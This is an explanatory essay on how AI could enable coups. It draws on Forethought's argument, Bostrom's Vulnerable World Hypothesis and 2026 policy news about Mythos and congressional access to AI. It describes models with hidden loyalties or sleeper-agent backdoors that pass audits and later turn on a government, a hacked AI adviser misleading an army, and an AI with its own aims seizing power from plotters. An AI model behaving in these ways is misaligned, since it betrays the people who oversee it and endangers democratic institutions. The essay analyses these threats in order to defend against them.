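Open-weight models have kept outsiders within months of the frontier. The most serious worry about exclusive access is that one person or a small group could gain a much bigger lead and use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely plotters, and that even an established democracy could fall.

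Their argument concerns AI that outperforms top experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. When they wrote it in April 2025, AI was far from that level. In 2026 Mythos came close to it in hacking, but people still do most of the work of armies and governments.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who wants to close a parliament needs soldiers to surround it, officials to pay the soldiers, and engineers to keep the electricity running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter. They also expect a reward, but usually have to do the work first. Even dictators have to keep some promises, because a leader known for cheating supporters will struggle to recruit more.

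During the August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because special forces commanders refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow.

Refusing an order doesn't always stop it. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy gave up their jobs rather than do it, but the next official in line fired him. Their refusal mattered mainly because it alarmed Congress and the public.

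AI could remove this check gradually, and for ordinary reasons. An army buys autonomous weapons because its rivals have them, and a ministry automates its paperwork to save money. If those systems obey whoever runs the institution, that person can give orders that the former staff would have refused. Strikes also become less effective once AI can do the strikers' jobs. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace the allies who had helped, and would no longer need a reputation for keeping promises.

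### Three ways AI could help a coup

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. If nobody specifies what the robots should do when an order is illegal, they may obey it.

Another way to seize power is through hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its AI researchers build the next model to secretly serve his or her interests, and have that model pass the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the army might buy a system that passes every test and later turns on the government. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Those were simple demonstrations, and according to the paper, secretly doing this to a major model in 2025 would have been very hard. Anthropic's hidden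 limits in Fable 5 showed that a developer can make a public model serve some users badly without telling them, though the limits were not a secret loyalty.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, and it makes the other two worse. A leader with the best AI could use it to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors with weaker AI, or to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the army.

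### How access could become exclusive

Forethought expects fewer companies, and fewer people inside them, to have access to the most advanced AI. Rising costs may force some companies out, or a government may merge the leading projects for security reasons. Many employees now use the newest models because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, senior executives could keep the best model to themselves and run millions of copies.

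A lead of a few months may also become more valuable if capability growth accelerates. In the earlier example of a rolling six-month lag, the gap stayed constant because capability grew at a steady rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers growth that keeps accelerating, which would make a small early lead proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path.

A simple curve with this property is 1/(T − t), which rises without limit as the date t approaches T. If a follower is six months behind, the leader's output is 1 + 6/m times the follower's when the leader is m months from T. That is 1.1 times at five years from T, 1.5 times at one year and 7 times at one month. Shortages of chips, electricity or factories would keep real growth from following this curve all the way to T, so the danger depends on how much growth accelerates first. So far, open-weight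 models have stayed a fairly steady few months behind the leading models.

With a large enough lead in AI, a small group could hack an army's autonomous weapons, disable some and use the rest. It could also secretly design and build its own. It might not need many weapons, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

A coup can also succeed because people believe it has already succeeded. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises most of the army, and it tells everyone that the coup has broad support, whereas human advisers would have disagreed with one another.

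*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could gain this kind of power without plotting to. A government could come to depend so heavily on the company's AI for critical operations that it could no longer safely overrule the company.

### A plan that needs 1,000 people

Suppose a plan to seize power needs 1,000 people, and any one of them can stop it by warning a court or a newspaper. If each person independently has a probability r of doing so, the chance that nobody does is (1 − r)^1,000. If AI does the work of 980 of them, that chance rises to (1 − r)^20.

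| Chance that each person warns someone | Plan with 1,000 people stays secret | Plan with 20 people stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 98% |
| 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 82% |
| 10% | Practically never | 12% |

If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, AI takes it from almost certain exposure to probable secrecy. But this depends heavily on AI replacing almost everyone. If 700 of the 1,000 people are soldiers and guards, and AI can replace only office workers, the plan still needs 720 people and has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of staying secret. This is much closer to the situation in 2026, when AI can do a lot of office work but cannot occupy a building.

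The example also assumes that people decide independently, but in a real coup they watch each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone keeps quiet because they think the plotters have already won, and that otherwise each person has a 1% chance of giving a warning. The plan with 1,000 people now stays secret about 50% of the time, and the plan with 20 people about 91% of the time. AI still helps, but the larger plan is no longer hopeless without it. This may partly explain why more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, before plotters had AI.

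The 20 people who remain also differ from the original 1,000. A plotter can fill 20 places with close friends, which lowers r. But those 20 will know more of the plan than a typical soldier, and some must be engineers with the skill to sabotage it. If each has a 10% chance of warning someone, the plan will probably fail.

Finally, the AI might refuse. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so 980 copies provide roughly one chance of refusal instead of 980. If there is a 50% chance that the model refuses and alerts someone, the 82% falls to 41%. If the plan needs models from three companies, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing, the 82% falls to 10%. This is a good argument for buying military AI from several suppliers and for training every model to refuse.

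Exclusive access to AI matters at least as much as the number of people involved in a plot, because a warning helps only if someone can act on it. If the plotters have far better AI than the courts, police and army, exposure may come too late to stop them. Even a plan that stays secret until the last day may fail if the plotters' opponents have similar AI.

### Objections to the coup argument

Plotters who rely on AI also have to trust it. A reply in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take power, because they would have few humans to control it. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed briefly before the AI took over. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but a plotter reckless enough to ignore it would be more dangerous to everyone.

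*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not necessarily lead to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone arguing that it would has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Forethought does this better than most by describing how AI could replace the soldiers and officials who would otherwise resist. But most of its evidence that a coup would succeed comes from invented scenarios, which show that the idea is coherent but give little indication of how likely it is.

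### What Mythos adds to the argument

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one writer on AI policy updated Forethought's argument in light of the model. The writer inferred from British tests of its hacking ability that a smaller group could now disrupt a government at a decisive moment, and that the hacking of autonomous weapons had become a near-term threat.

The evidence supports only part of this argument. The British tests did not involve a military system, and no country has replaced most of its soldiers with machines that a hacker could take over. Disruption is also much easier than control, because hackers who shut down a capital's phone network would still have to get people to obey them.

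Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, saw another demonstration behind closed doors in June. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money, which it did. Mythos then found and fixed the same flaw. A criminal could do great harm with this ability, but governing a country takes far more than being able to steal from banks.

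The writer's point about access is stronger. Because Anthropic alone chose the Glasswing partners, anyone planning a coup would have reason to bribe, threaten or infiltrate the company. But dozens of organisations, some of them fierce competitors, could each see what the model could do, so Glasswing was not exclusive access in Forethought's sense.

### Bostrom's argument for stronger states

Giving everyone the same AI would prevent exclusive access, but some capabilities could be disastrous if everyone had them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it was luck that a bomb instead needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

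The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The world currently has limited power to stop individuals before they act or to make states cooperate. Some people would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, and Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 worldwide.

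Bostrom suggests that persuading half of them to change their minds might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. If a technology lets one person kill a billion people, the 4,000 still willing to do so are far too many.

Bostrom therefore argues that protecting against every technology of this kind would require extremely effective policing, and in some cases strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

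Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build this system. The paper warns that such surveillance could protect despotic governments from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control private life. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some of those it watches.

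The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that focusing on unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. His point about data is a fair challenge to any claim about a trend, but a single discovery could make the world vulnerable without any earlier trend.

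Software flaws support Bostrom's argument less well than engineered viruses do, because a patch can close a flaw for good. Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, or as soon as possible afterwards. That principle supports giving people who write patches a head start, but it supports a permanent monopoly only if defence can never catch up. Even then, Bostrom would have to weigh the danger of tyranny.

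### How many people should have access

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because there are many options between one holder and everybody. Suppose a capability lets a single user destroy a city, and one user in a million would do it. These are the chances that at least one user would:

| Who has the capability | Users | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | 1,000 | 0.1% |
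| Ten institutions | 10,000 | 1% |
| The general public | 10 million | Over 99.9% |

Going from one institution to ten ends exclusive access and avoids most of the danger of public release. But it still makes disaster ten times as likely. That may be too high a price for the design of a deadly virus, and it is a small one for a tool that plans election campaigns. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different capabilities:

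| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, or otherwise many trusted groups, including every major party |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then others, while several parties watch for misuse |
| AI research | Many employees and independent auditors |
| Weapons design | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

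The ten institutions also have to be independent. If a president can dismiss the heads of all ten, they provide little more protection than one would. So Forethought wants the legislature, auditors and people from rival parties to share access, or at least oversee how others use it.

With access, a court's technical expert could check a claim like the one in June that outsiders had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Legislators' staff could compare officials' descriptions of a model with what it does. An opposition party could secure its own email and test whether the model treats its requests the same way as the governing party's. Auditors need more than a chat window, because finding a hidden loyalty in a model may require the training data, the code and a record of who changed it.

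Bostrom has a similar idea for surveillance, called "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each decision-maker would see only the information they needed. Until such a system exists, he suggests more modest measures, including background checks in some laboratories and closer checks on buyers of biological supplies.

Bostrom mainly wants to control ordinary people who might use a dangerous technology. Forethought mainly wants to control powerful people who already have it, so its rules would have to restrain even a chief executive, for example by requiring several people to approve access to a model without safeguards.

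A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that other powerful people would resist losing their own protections, and that many leaders might never plan a coup unless an easy opportunity appeared. This is plausible for a company executive but less reassuring for a president who can declare an emergency and order officials to remove the protections.

### Safeguards in place by late 2026

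AI companies and governments have adopted parts of this programme, mostly the parts that leave their own leaders in control.

| Safeguard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models refuse to help seize power | Anthropic has published such a rule |
| Defenders get hacking tools first | Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and monitor the users themselves |
| Several companies supply military AI | The Pentagon has several suppliers, though it excluded one for refusing its terms |
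| Legislature shares access | Senate offices have ordinary chatbots |
| Outsiders inspect AI use inside companies | Amodei has proposed this as a legal requirement |
| Independent parties control surveillance | US agencies have bought Americans' location data without a warrant |

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its models should behave. Claude should refuse to help concentrate illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks, according to a summary by The Gentle Light that cites Amanda Askell of Anthropic. This is close to what Forethought recommended, and it gives the AI some of a soldier's power to refuse orders. But Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document, and an exception would matter most in a model built for an army or a spy agency.

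An article in Lawfare objects to Anthropic calling its document for Claude a "constitution". A country's constitution protects the people by limiting a ruler's power, whereas Anthropic wrote this document mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic can also rewrite it, and outsiders would need access to the model and its training to check that Claude follows it.

Congress has had less access. FedScoop reported that the Senate approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for staff. But *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices were not authorised to use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. Garbarino saw what Mythos could do because Anthropic chose to show him.

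Lawmakers increasingly rely on the products they are supposed to oversee. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. There is no evidence that any of these products secretly favours its maker, but Congress would have difficulty detecting it if one did.

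Giving restricted hacking models to all 535 members' offices would be risky, because many offices could not keep them secure. With a shared technical office, far fewer people would need access. Congress had an in-house technology office until 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) proposes rebuilding it. In March the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform to support Congress's own researchers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the value of the free usage Anthropic promised its first Glasswing partners.

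Access was uneven within the executive branch too. Two months after the NSA reportedly began using Mythos, technology leaders at other agencies still lacked clear White House instructions on how to get it for their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The courts and opposition parties may have had no early access, since none appears among the partners that Anthropic, OpenAI or the government has publicly named.

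Congress has been slow to turn any of this into law. In late August the FRONTIER Act was still awaiting a committee session to amend it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted that session in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, hoped to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The White House's unpublished review framework reportedly limits access for developers' own staff, so it may make access more exclusive for a time. Forethought wants many employees to keep access to the best models so that they can notice misuse. During the review, the people best able to recognise a hidden loyalty in a model could have less access to it than the officials who might benefit from that loyalty.
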